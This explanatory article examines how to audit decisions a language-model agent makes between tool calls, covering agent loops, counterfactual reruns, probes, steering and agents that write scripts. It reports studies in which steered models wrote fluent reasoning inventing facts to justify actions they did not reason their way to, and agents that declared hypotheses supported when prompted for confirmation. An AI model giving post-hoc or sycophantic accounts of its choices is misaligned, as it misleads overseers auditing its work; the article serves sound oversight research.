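# Neural decisions that remain hidden between an agent's tool calls

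## What an agent's record shows and what the model computes between its entries

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by calling tools, which are functions that search a database, run a command, send a message or pay out money. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs each call, returns the result to the model and ends the run. Every action passes through the harness, so the harness can store all the prompts, calls and results in order. This stored sequence is the record of the run, and anyone checking the agent's work afterwards can read it. An artifact is a call, script, file or answer that the agent leaves open to inspection.

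At every step, between one tool result and the next call, a neural network turns the text it has received into new text. The agent's record has no entry for the computation that determines which call comes next. Researchers say the network makes "decisions" at these points, meaning only that it could have produced several outputs and produced one of them.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's software agent Codex follows, and other agents follow much the same one. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools (each with a name, a description and its parameters) and the user's message. The model receives this prompt as tokens, the numbered fragments of text that language models read and write, and generates a reply one token at a time. For each new token, the network computes a score for every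 token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text from which the network computes the next.

A tool call is a stretch of this generated text. In the format that OpenAI documents for gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, the model writes the function's name in a message header, then the arguments in JSON, a structured notation, and then a marker at which the serving software stops generating. A parser extracts the name and arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness executes the function, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In Codex, the old prompt is normally an exact prefix of the new one, so each step adds to the record without erasing anything. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call, which the harness treats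 as the end.

Some harness settings take part of the choice away from the network. The *Tool Calling* section of the manual for vLLM, an open-source program for running models, lists several. An operator can require at least one call, or can specify the function and leave the model to fill in only the arguments. The software can also force the arguments to fit the tool's declared format, which under vLLM guarantees "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one". Anyone who reads a record without knowing these settings may think the model chose to make a call that the operator required.

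*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) puts one step of the loop into a formula:

a_t = π_θ(· | H_t), with H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t)

Here o_0 is the initial prompt, each later o is something the agent receives, such as a tool result, and each a is something the model produces. H_t is the whole history up to step t, and π_θ is the model with parameters θ, which assigns a probability to every possible next action. A full record contains the history and the action, but not the workings of π_θ or the other actions to which it gave some probability at that step.

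### A refund in three calls

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to answer complaints. The shop instructs it to refund damaged goods up to thirty days after delivery and to offer store credit after that. Its tools are find_user, get_order, issue_refund, issue_credit and transfer_to_person. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

The model calls find_user with the customer's e-mail address, and the result lists two recent orders, 7731 and 7790. It calls get_order for 7731, and the result shows one kettle, priced at 48 euros, paid for by card and delivered twelve days ago. It then calls issue_refund for order 7731 with the amount 48.00, and the function returns the status "accepted". Finally, the model tells the customer that her money is on its way, and the run ends because that message contains no call. To produce this one-page record, the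 network had to make five kinds of decisions, some of them more than once.

| Decision | How it fell in this run | How else it could have fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool or answer | Calls find_user at once | Asks the customer for an order number |
| Which tool | issue_refund | issue_credit, or transfer_to_person |
| Which arguments | Order 7731, 48.00 euros | Order 7790, or part of the price |
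| What a result means | "Accepted" means that the refund went through | "Accepted" means that the request awaits review |
| Whether to stop | Writes to the customer after one refund | Looks at order 7790 as well |

The reading of a result has no entry in the record at all, and shows only in the call or message that follows. The place where a run goes wrong can also differ from the place where the damage appears. Had the cracked kettle belonged to order 7790, issue_refund would have paid out the wrong sum, but the mistake would date from the moment the model opened order 7731. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, holds that this is the usual case: the step that executes a harmful action is mostly a different step from the one that decided on it. (Some agents write a whole script with its own loops and branches in place of single calls, and then one artifact contains many such steps.)

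### What the refund call does and why the model made it

There are two separate questions about the refund call, and the first is what happens when the harness runs it. An engineer can answer that completely without knowing anything about the model. She reads the source code of issue_refund, looks up order 7731, and finds that the call will transfer 48 euros from the shop's account to the customer's card and add a line to the ledger. If she has doubts, she can run the call against a test copy of the database.

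The other question is why the network produced this call and not, say, issue_credit. Several explanations fit the record, because each would yield the same string of characters. The network may have compared twelve days with the limit of thirty. It may have responded to the word "refund" in the customer's message and to a tool with the same word in its name. Or it may have followed a habit from training, in which complaints about broken goods lead to refunds whatever the date. Even if this call was entirely correct, the reason for it matters when the next customer writes about a kettle that arrived forty-five days ago. A network that compares dates will offer her store credit, while one that matches words will give her a refund against the shop's rules.

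The tool's source code explains what the refund did, but not why the model chose it. Anthropic notes that a model receives a tool's description and results but never its implementation, so the code played no part in the choice. The shop's policy is a more plausible explanation, since it is in the prompt and the refund complies with it. Compliance justifies the call but doesn't show what caused it, because a network that ignored the policy could have issued the same refund.

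It is easier to trace where a value in a tool call came from than to tell whether a rule influenced the call. For one booking action, *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) separates the question of which policy led to the choice of tool from the question of where the reservation number came from. Earlier methods ranked the entries of a record to find a single "primary" one, but a single entry cannot answer both questions. In the refund run, the number 7731 first appears in the result of find_user, so it almost certainly came from there. Searching for matching text cannot show whether the thirty-day rule had any influence. Giving the record to a second language model and asking it to name the responsible step does not work well either. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14 per cent on the Who&When benchmark.

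Better evidence on why a model made a tool call has to come from rerunning the agent with changed inputs, from any reasoning the model wrote down, or from the numbers inside the network.

### Repeated runs

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes the general method. The experimenter deletes or replaces one event in a run, lets the agent continue from that point, and compares the outcomes:

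ΔU(e_i) = U(τ) − U(τ[e_i → ∅])

τ is the original run, e_i the event, and U a score for the outcome, such as whether the agent reached its goal. For the refund, the experimenter would edit the result of get_order so that the kettle arrived forty-five days ago, leave everything else alone and let the model go on from there a hundred times. Suppose the model issued a refund in 97 of a hundred runs with the true date and in 4 with the false one. Then the date governed the choice. With 97 and 95 it hardly mattered. One run on each side would prove little, because the model picks its tokens partly at random, and Shah's tool accordingly compares distributions of outcomes and attaches a confidence interval to every effect.

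Two causes can mask each other. If the policy text and the customer's wording are each enough to produce a refund, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Shah addresses this by estimating Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over many combinations of the other steps. The outside world is a harder problem. The survey identifies operations that cannot be undone, external services that change between runs, and random seeds that a text record does not preserve. A shop cannot repeatedly pay the same customer for an experiment, so the payment system has to be simulated.

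Repeated runs with changed inputs require no access to the model's internals, so they are the natural choice for anyone who rents a model from a company. They can show, for example, that changing a date in a particular way changes the tool call, but not how the network gets from the date to the call. They also cover only the changes that somebody thought to try.

### Written reasoning

Many models generate a passage of reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they act. In the refund run, the model might write that delivery was twelve days ago, that the limit is thirty, and that a refund is therefore due. The same network produces both this text and the tool call, so although the text seems to explain the call, it remains to be explained why the network produced that text and not another.

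The text can influence what the model does next, since the network computes every later token from the tokens before it. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures that influence sentence by sentence. The method cuts the reasoning off just before a sentence, generates many new continuations, and keeps those in which the new sentence means something different. It then compares their final answers with the answers that follow the original sentence, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Models often bring a deleted idea back a few sentences later, so a small effect may mean only that the idea returned. The paper therefore adds a second measure for runs in which the idea never appears.

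There is direct evidence that a model's written reasoning can justify a choice it did not cause. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) altered the internal state of reasoning models, which made some of them switch between calling a tool and not calling it. In the reasoning that followed, the models often argued for the new action and did not mention anything odd, even though the intervention had caused the switch. This does not show that written reasoning never drives a choice, but it does mean that an auditor cannot tell from a fluent and sensible reason alone whether the reasoning caused the choice.

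Often the auditor does not get the reasoning anyway. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* explains that its interface returns a summary written by a different model, that no setting returns the raw text, and that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return an empty field by default. OpenAI's interface does not show reasoning tokens either. A Codex record may contain a short summary next to an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can read and the user cannot. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter list that includes another encrypted item. After that, the auditor cannot read part of the history on which the model acts. Open-weight models are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to pass on the full text of the reasoning.

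### Hidden states

A language model computes a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state or activation, for every token at every layer. Each layer adds to this vector, and after the last layer the network converts it into scores for the possible next tokens. Whatever leads the model to write issue_refund rather than issue_credit has to pass through these vectors. Reading them requires the model's weights, so most published experiments use open-weight models, many of them small. Only the company that runs a closed model can read that model's hidden states.

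The simplest instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. For the refund they might collect several hundred complaints, save the hidden state **x** at one layer just before the model starts its reply, and label each case 1 if the model went on to issue a refund and 0 if it did not. Esakkiraja and colleagues use logistic regression:

ŷ = σ(**w** · **x**), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

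Training sets the weights **w**, and σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 or more counts as a prediction of "tool". If the probe does well on cases outside its training set, the information is present at that layer and that token, but the model may not use it. The probe may also be detecting the topic of the request rather than a decision. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) could read from the hidden state which tool a request needed, but a separate text encoder that saw only the request did about as well, since the topic of a request often indicates the tool. They therefore also compared tools within a single topic, which in the shop example would mean refunds against store credit.

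Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three complaints that ended in a refund score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two that ended without one score 0.6 and 0.2. The refund case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it can make an alarm for rare events look more reliable than it is. Suppose one call in a hundred is wrong, and an alarm catches 80 per cent of the wrong calls but also goes off for 10 per cent of the right ones. A thousand calls would then produce 8 justified alarms and 99 false ones.

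Steering goes beyond reading and tests for a cause. Researchers average the hidden states of the cases with a refund and of the cases without, and subtract one average from the other. Then they add the difference **v**, multiplied by a strength α, to the hidden state during a new run:

**h′** = **h** + α**v**

If pushing the model's internal state in one direction makes it issue refunds where it used to offer credit, then changing the state in that direction changes the behaviour. A push of the same size in an irrelevant direction should do nothing, and when Esakkiraja and colleagues tried a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, no decision flipped. Even with this control, a strong push can put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, so the result shows what can change the choice but not what normally does. Near the last layer, the push may also simply raise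 the score of the tool's name, much as if someone had typed its first letters for the model. Wu and colleagues therefore compared their steering direction, layer by layer, with one built only to raise that score.

Activation patching avoids artificial vectors. The researcher runs the model twice, once with the kettle delivered twelve days ago and once with it delivered forty-five days ago, and copies a hidden state, or the output of a single component, from the first run into the second. If the second run now tends towards a refund, the copied piece carries part of what distinguished the two cases. Wu and colleagues used this method to look for individual components that carry part of the choice between tools. Because the copied values come from a real run, their size is natural, but the mixture of the two runs may still never occur in normal use. The result also depends on which two runs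 are compared. If the prompts differ only in the delivery date, patching can locate the influence of the date but not of anything the prompts share, including the customer's plain request for a refund. A component can also look unimportant because another one carries the same information, which is the problem of the two sufficient causes inside the network.

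## Agents that write scripts: which decisions move into code

Researchers use probes and patching to look for decisions inside the network, but developers can also move some decisions out of it by letting the model write scripts. The model writes a script with loops, conditions and variables, and the harness runs it. The code then makes many of the decisions that the network would otherwise have made between tool calls. Anyone can read that code, and some developers present this approach as clearer as well as faster.

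### Programs in place of single calls

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, the best-known early form of this approach. Each action is a piece of Python code, and the interpreter's output, including any error messages, becomes the model's next input. Unlike a single JSON call, a program can store a result in a variable, pass it to a second tool and repeat the sequence for every item in a list. Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on 82 tasks of their own, most of which required several tools, and code was the best or joint best format for 12 of the models. The strongest model, a preview version of GPT-4, solved 74.4 per cent of the tasks with code and 52.4 per cent with JSON calls, averaging 5.5 turns with code and 7.6 with JSON.

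Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, applied the idea to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside systems. To attach the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting to a customer's file, a model that makes ordinary tool calls has to receive the transcript from one call and write it out again as an argument of the next. Anthropic estimates that this could add 50,000 tokens. In a script, a variable holds the transcript and the network never processes it. A script can also fetch a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and print only five of them.

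Later that month Anthropic added the method to its interface under the name "programmatic tool calling". According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, the model writes Python in which the tools appear as functions, and an isolated container runs it. When the code calls one of these functions, it pauses, and the interface sends a request to the developer's software, which runs the tool and returns the result. The result goes to the waiting code and stays out of the prompt. When the script finishes, the model receives only its output, usually what it printed. Each request has a "caller" field that identifies the script that made it, so the developer can log every call and match it to its script.

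Anthropic's own measurements are mostly favourable to scripts. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports that token use fell from 43,588 to 27,297 on complex research tasks, and that accuracy rose from 25.6 to 28.5 per cent on an internal test of knowledge retrieval. Anthropic's later documentation reports a less favourable result on τ²-bench, a set of airline, retail and telecom tasks in which each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence. Scripts left the scores unchanged and cost about 8 per cent more.

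Outside tests also found that the benefit varies. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared scripts with JSON calls on 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Eleven did at least as well with scripts, but the average over all 14 was slightly lower with scripts (77.0 against 78.6 per cent), because three older OpenAI models kept writing line breaks in a form that Python rejects. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) left two coding agents with only a tool that runs code. Pass rates changed by less than three percentage points. Costs ranged from 25 per cent lower to 14 per cent higher, depending on the agent and the kind of task, though the increase could be due to chance.

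### Twenty employees and one limit

In a simplified version of Anthropic's example of the method, a manager asks which of 20 employees went over the travel limit last quarter. The prompt contains their staff numbers and the company's travel policy. A tool called get_expenses returns one employee's itemized expenses for a given quarter.

With one call per turn, the harness queries the model 21 times, once for each of the 20 calls and once for the answer. All the expense lines end up in the prompt, between 1,000 and 2,000 of them if each person has 50 to 100, as in Anthropic's version. With a script, the harness queries the model twice. The first time, the model writes something like this (with the list of staff numbers shortened):

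```
team = ["E01", "E02", ..., "E20"]
LIMIT = 3000
over = []
for person in team:
    items = get_expenses(person, "2026-Q3")
    total = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    if total > LIMIT:
        over.append((person, total))
print(over)
```

The second time, the model receives the printed list and writes to the manager.

Many models can also request all 20 lookups in a single turn, and then two queries are enough without a script. But the expense lines still go into the prompt, and the network still has to add them up and compare the totals. For an auditor, where the arithmetic takes place therefore matters more than the number of queries. Long lists of parallel calls can also be incomplete. Patel and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 issued every required call up to 70 at a time, but when the task required 100, it issued the full set only with a script.

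The history on which the model acts is different too. In the notation used for the agent loop, the answer after 20 separate calls depends on

H_20 = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, a_19, o_20)

where o_1 to o_20 are the 20 sets of expenses. With a script s, it depends on

H_1 = (o_0, a_0, o_1), with o_1 = s(r_1, …, r_20)

Here a_0 is the text of the script, r_1 to r_20 are the same sets of expenses, and o_1 is the printed list. If two sets of expense data lead to the same printed list, the model assigns the same probabilities to every possible answer. The developer's log contains all 20 results, but an auditor can rule out that a strange hotel bill swayed the answer unless the bill changed the list. An auditor couldn't do this with an ordinary record, because anything in the prompt might have influenced the answer.

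### Decisions in the code and decisions around it

| Decision | One call per turn | One script |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to look up next | Network, before each call | The `for` loop |
| What a person spent in all | Network, from the lines in its prompt | `sum` |
| Whether that is too much | Network | `total > LIMIT` |
| Which value the next step uses | Network, by writing it out again | A variable |
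| When to stop looking | Network, after each result | The end of the list |
| Which limit and which quarter | Network | Network, once, while writing |
| What to do about a missing record | Network, when it meets one | Network, in advance or not at all |
| Whether to use a script | Does not arise | Network |
| What to tell the manager | Network | Network, from the printed list |

When a script passes values between tools, a reader can trace exactly where a number came from. In one of Patel and colleagues' tasks, the model had to compute the circumference of a circle with one tool and use it as the side of a square in a second. The script called the first tool, ignored its result, and calculated 2π × 7 itself. The test tools only echoed their arguments, so the first call did not return a circumference. The script does not show whether the model wrote its own formula for that reason or would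 have done the same with a working tool.

Stopping is just as visible. Anthropic's documentation includes a loop that checks servers one after another and ends at the first healthy one, by means of a single `break`. (A harness can also cap the number of calls from outside, whatever the model writes.)

The network still chooses whether to write a script. Anthropic's interface lets a developer mark a tool as callable directly, from code, or both, but it cannot force the model to call a particular tool from code. In some of Patel and colleagues' tasks, models skipped the lookups and answered from memory, for instance when naming the three most populous countries.

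The limit and the quarter are now visible in the code, but the network filled them in as constants. The code also contains choices that are harder to recognize. Anthropic's published script for the question "Which team members exceeded their Q3 travel budget?" looks up the engineering department, which the question does not mention, and treats every line from the expense tool as a travel expense. Both choices may be right in context, but a reader who only checks whether the code runs will not notice either.

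*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) calls such choices implicit assumptions. An assumption is implicit if the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also satisfy the prompt but change the code's behavior on at least one input. In 180 programming tasks with ambiguous prompts, every piece of generated code contained at least two implicit assumptions, and the average was 3.8. A seven-line function for finding two numbers that add up to a target contained four. It returned the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers, assumed that only one pair exists, returned an empty list if there was none, and used extra memory to save time.

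Human programmers often notice such gaps before they write the code and ask about them. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes how this step disappears when a model turns the request directly into a program, and calls the risk "assumption injection".

The expenses script has no line for a missing record. If the database returns an error message instead of a list, the program crashes, and the model receives the error and can try again. If the database returns an empty list, the sum is zero, the employee counts as within the limit, and the printed list is the same as if he had never travelled. In the run with 21 queries, the empty result would have been in the prompt, where the network might have responded to it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of agents that work through code, lists "silent execution errors" as one way that actions written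 as code can fail. The missing line is also hard to interpret as a decision, because the network would write the same script whether it computed something about empty records and discarded it or computed nothing about them.

After the script has run, the network still has to turn the output into an answer. Wang and colleagues warn that their agent may invent the content of a variable that it never printed, and other agents misread correct output. The wording of the prompt can also change the conclusion without changing the numbers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Claude Code and Codex repeatedly tested a hypothesis about immigration and social policy. When the prompt asked for confirmation, the share of Claude Code's runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 per cent, although the estimates from its scripts hardly changed.

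### How far the script explains the agent

Wang and colleagues call the code that their agent runs "interpretable". Anthropic writes that with programmatic calling, loops and conditions are "explicit in code rather than implicit in Claude's reasoning". This is correct for everything inside the loop, and very useful. If employee E07 is on the list, the comparison with LIMIT put her there, and a total of 2,900 euros would have kept her off it. An experimenter needed a hundred runs with each delivery date to establish that the date determined the kettle refund. For E07, reading one line is enough, because that line caused her to be listed and is not a justification added afterwards.

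An engineer can also test the script before running it on real data. She replaces get_expenses with a function that returns invented data, including one person at 2,999 euros, one at 3,000, one at 3,001 and one without records. The person without records exposes the missing line. The script returns the same list every time it gets the same data, which a network that samples its tokens does not guarantee. Anthropic's interface also allows an automatic check before any tool runs, because the response that contains the first tool request also contains the script, and the tinital tool call waits for the developer's software to act on the request. The waiting code times out after about four minutes, so a person reviewing the script would have to finish within that time.

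Many checks require only the script and the log of calls. An accountant can use them to find out whether the agent applied the same limit to all 20 people and whether it looked at anyone else's expenses. If the network had instead read each person's expenses separately to produce the answer, she could not have found out from any text whether it applied the same limit each time.

As with the kettle refund, the difficulty is predicting the next case. Suppose the figure 3,000 appears in the travel policy and, by coincidence, in an example in the description of `get_expenses`. The network may have taken it from either place. Next quarter the company raises the limit to 3,500 euros and updates the policy, but nobody updates the tool description. A network that draws on the policy will write `LIMIT = 3500`, while one that copies the example will write `LIMIT = 3000` again and report people who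 stayed within the new limit. The first script is identical in both cases, so testing it can't show which source the network used.

The model might have added a comment, such as "limit from travel policy, section 4". Comments by language models are fairly reliable descriptions of what code does. *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025) tested models that are now old, using an automatic classifier that found at most 4 per cent of their comments inconsistent with the code, compared with 15 per cent of comments by human programmers. But the code doesn't show where the number 3,000 came from, so nobody can check this comment against it.

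Like written reasoning, a code comment is generated text and can affect what follows. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) describes an experiment in which weaker models received comments from a stronger source. Comments that described a correct solution raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 17.2 per cent on average. Comments on an unrelated problem lowered it by 20.8 per cent. Comments that looked like the correct ones but described a wrong solution made no difference, which suggests that the models mostly did not follow them. A comment can therefore influence the code below it, or the code can depart from the comment, and the finished file looks equally orderly in either case.

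*Making Software Meaningful* (2026) treats this as a general problem with autonomous agents, because people have to judge what an agent did, and why, from a record the agent largely produced itself. One proposed rule lets a research agent commit a change to its code only after tying the change to a hypothesis formed beforehand. This prevents the agent from supplying a reason afterwards, but it doesn't establish that the hypothesis led to the change.

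In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave data-analysis agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and left the rest of the analysis to the agents. Their 4,946 runs covered four models and three datasets. One hypothesis was that ideology and policy views are more closely linked in people who watch more television news. Estimates for this hypothesis ranged from negative to positive, even among runs that had passed an automated audit. Visible differences between the scripts in control variables, regression methods and treatment of survey years account for much of this spread.

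A script does not show why the agent made those choices. Bertran and colleagues also varied the persona in the prompt, from an analyst who finds the hypothesis implausible to one encouraged to hunt for supporting results. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two personas, depending on the dataset. Someone who reads a single defensible script from this collection can list its control variables, but cannot tell whether the agent would have picked others under a neutral prompt. Even the same prompt does not always lead to the same analysis. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), a smaller test that used one dataset and did not let the models revise their code, reported that agents reached different conclusions about the same task.

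Bertran and colleagues found the effect of the persona through repeated runs, which take little effort for the expenses script. The engineer changes the limit in the policy to 3,500, leaves the tool description as it is, and has the model write the script 50 times. She then counts how many scripts begin with the new figure, without needing to run any of them.

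## Calling a tool or not: a decision readable before the written reasoning starts

The simplest choice in the agent loop is whether to call a tool or answer in words. The record always includes which one happened, so researchers can label thousands of runs without interpreting them. Reasoning models appear to make this choice in the text they write first. This text covers the available tools and whether one fits the request, and the model then calls it or explains why it can't help. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether a probe can predict the outcome from the hidden state before the model starts writing this reasoning.

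### Probes before, during and after the reasoning

The experiment ran two small open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two collections of requests. In the first, the When2Call benchmark, the right response may be a tool call, a direct answer, a question about missing details or an admission that no available tool can help. A tool call is right in about 57 per cent of cases. The second collection combines two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one where the available tool fits the request and one where it doesn't.

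The researchers first ran the models on the requests without intervening and labelled each run by what the model did. They then extracted hidden states at nine positions, from the last token before the reasoning to the first token after it, and trained a separate logistic probe for each position and each layer they sampled. They tested every probe on requests outside its training set.

Before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. AUROC dropped about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, then was close to 1.0 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the reasoning introduces uncertainty, which causes the dip. The cause could also be more trivial, because the hidden state partly reflects the current token. Just before the reasoning, that token is the same piece of formatting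 in every run, but 5 per cent in, it differs between runs. The network can still draw on earlier positions, so the decision may still be available to it even when a probe cannot find it at one token.

The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at its end in over 80 per cent of runs, and the later prediction almost always matched what the model did. In the remaining runs, fewer than a fifth, the reasoning may have changed the outcome or the early probe may have been wrong. Early and late predictions agreed less often for gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers tested separately. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that probes can also predict the next action of other models on arithmetic and factual questions.

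### Obvious requests

A probe can predict whether a model will call a tool before the written reasoning starts, even if the model has not yet decided. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, anyone who reads the prompt can guess that a competent model won't call it. A probe that detects this mismatch between request and tool will therefore predict the action well. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) acknowledges the same problem with early predictions of whether a model will refuse a request, since some prompts are so unambiguous that the right decision is trivial.

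Wu and colleagues compared their results for the choice between tools with those of a classifier that sees only the text, but Esakkiraja and colleagues report no such comparison. It is especially needed for the BFCL collection, because its two parts differ by design in whether the tool fits, so the text alone might predict the decision.

A probe can also reach a high AUROC when many cases are undecided. Suppose that 60 of 100 requests are obvious and 40 are unclear, and that half of each group ends in a call. The probe gives high scores to the obvious calls, low scores to the obvious non-calls and random scores in between to the rest. AUROC is the share of pairs of a call and a non-call in which the call scores higher, and there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 such pairs. The 30 obvious calls score higher in all 1,500 of their pairs. The 20 unclear calls score higher in all 600 of their pairs with obvious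 non-calls and in about half of their 400 pairs with unclear ones. The AUROC is therefore about 2,300 / 2,500 = 0.92.

AUROC = (1,500 + 600 + 200) / 2,500 = 0.92

This probe would be correct on 80 of the 100 requests. Both numbers are near the lower end of the published results, yet the hidden state would contain no information about the outcome of the 40 requests where reasoning could matter most.

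Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, ran a similar test with a text-only baseline. Their agent calls no tool, but it also chooses between acting and not acting: it follows a group conversation and must decide whether to speak now or stay silent. The model, Qwen3-8B, can run with its reasoning switched on or off. The conversations are synthetic, and many contain a gap the agent could fill, such as a factual error or an undefined term. A probe might merely learn to tell conversations with gaps from ordinary chat, so Mendi and Bent trained and tested their probes within one type of gap at a time.

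With reasoning switched on, the probe before the first reasoning token reached an AUROC of 0.664, against 0.631 for a classifier that used only word frequencies, a difference within the margin of error. The probe's AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and was 0.976 at the end. By then the model has usually written down its conclusion, so the last probe may be detecting that text. When the same model was fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.997, against 0.621 for a classifier that used only the text, so the method can find an early decision when there is one.

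A second set of probes classified the gap into one of five types. Before the reasoning, they were right in 50.6 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for guessing and about 29 per cent for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, their accuracy had fallen to 33.5 per cent. So the model's state before reasoning contained a good deal of information about the situation but little about what to do in it. On a benchmark where the situation dictates the action, a probe that detects only the situation could easily appear to detect the model's choice of action.

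This result is limited because the readings taken along the reasoning covered only 196 items and most of the tests used three-line excerpts. When Mendi and Bent used whole conversations, they found a modest early signal beyond the text, but it was much weaker than the signal after the reasoning.

Even where the answer forms during the reasoning, the text may not show when. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked three reasoning models on four benchmarks and found a point in the reasoning where the likelihood of the final answer rose sharply and then stayed high. Expressions of uncertainty were equally frequent before and after that point, so a reader could not use them to locate it.

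### Steering towards a call and away from one

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether the early signal influences the decision by turning it into a steering vector, **v** = **μ₊** − **μ₋**. Here **μ₊** is the average hidden state just before the reasoning in runs with a call, and **μ₋** is the same average in runs without one. They multiplied **v** by a strength α and added it as in the refund example. A positive α pushes towards a call and a negative one away from it. They tried strengths of 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the hidden states are much larger and they used 10, 20 and 30. For each direction, they took 100 new requests on which the unsteered model had done the opposite. The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting.

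| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented, reasoning on | Calls induced, reasoning on | Calls prevented, reasoning off | Calls induced, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 | 18 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 | not tested | not tested |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 | not tested | not tested |

With reasoning on, the flip rates thus run from 11 to 79 per cent. The unrelated control direction, at a similar size, flipped none.

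In one example, a user tells Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only tool is set_volume. Before the reasoning starts, the probe's estimated probability of a call is 0.16. Without steering, the model writes that the tool can change the volume but cannot play music, and tells the user that it can't play the song. With steering at strength 12, the reasoning starts similarly, and the model again writes that the request is about music, not volume. It then writes that the user may be asking for set_volume, since that is the available tool, and decides to set the volume to 100. It calls the tool with that value, which appears nowhere in the request.

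Steering in the other direction produced equally plausible text. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally reasons for five sentences and then calls the search tool. The steered model cited the example "New York, NY" from the tool's description, wrote at length about whether it also needed a state, and ended by asking the user for one.

Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the unsteered one and assigned it to one of six categories. Across both steered models and both benchmarks, steering induced 215 calls, and the two judges assigned the same category to 161 of them. In 108 of these, the steered model invented a fact, a default value or a user's wish to support the call. In 48, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it with a weak argument. Another 4 visibly wavered, and 1 argued fluently without any conflict. Where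 steering prevented a call, the judges agreed on 88 cases, of which 32 wavered between the two actions, 29 hedged at greater length, 23 argued smoothly for not making the call, and 4 invented support.

Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as rationalization, and the Baby Shark text does read like it. But the judges knew which response had been steered and in which direction. The experiment's design also partly explains the high number of inventions. Many of the requests used to induce calls had no suitable tool or lacked a necessary detail, so a model could hardly argue for a call without inventing or ignoring something.

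### Two routes from the vector to the call

The vector comes from the hidden state before the reasoning, but the researchers added it while the model processed the prompt and generated every later token. The vector could therefore have produced the call directly, without the reasoning affecting it. Or it could have gradually shifted the reasoning until it led to a call, in which case the written reasoning would also be a cause of the call.

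The results for Qwen3-4B give the second route some support. On When2Call, the vector induced 62 per cent of calls with reasoning on and 29 per cent with reasoning off, and reasoning also raised the flip rate in the other three comparisons. The doubling on When2Call would be hard to explain if the reasoning had no influence on the action, although a longer text also gives the vector more tokens to act on. A cleaner test would be to copy the steered reasoning into an unsteered run and see which action follows.

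In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the unsteered model had written more on average for requests whose decisions flipped under steering than for those whose decisions did not. For calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the averages were 420 and 158 tokens. Again, the vector seems to have mostly changed decisions on harder requests, where the model would have deliberated for longer anyway.

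The steering strength also matters. Adding **v** once moves the average hidden state of runs without a tool call to the average of runs with one. A strength of 12 moves it twelve times as far, probably well outside the normal range. At the weakest setting, with reasoning on, between 3 and 29 per cent of decisions flipped.

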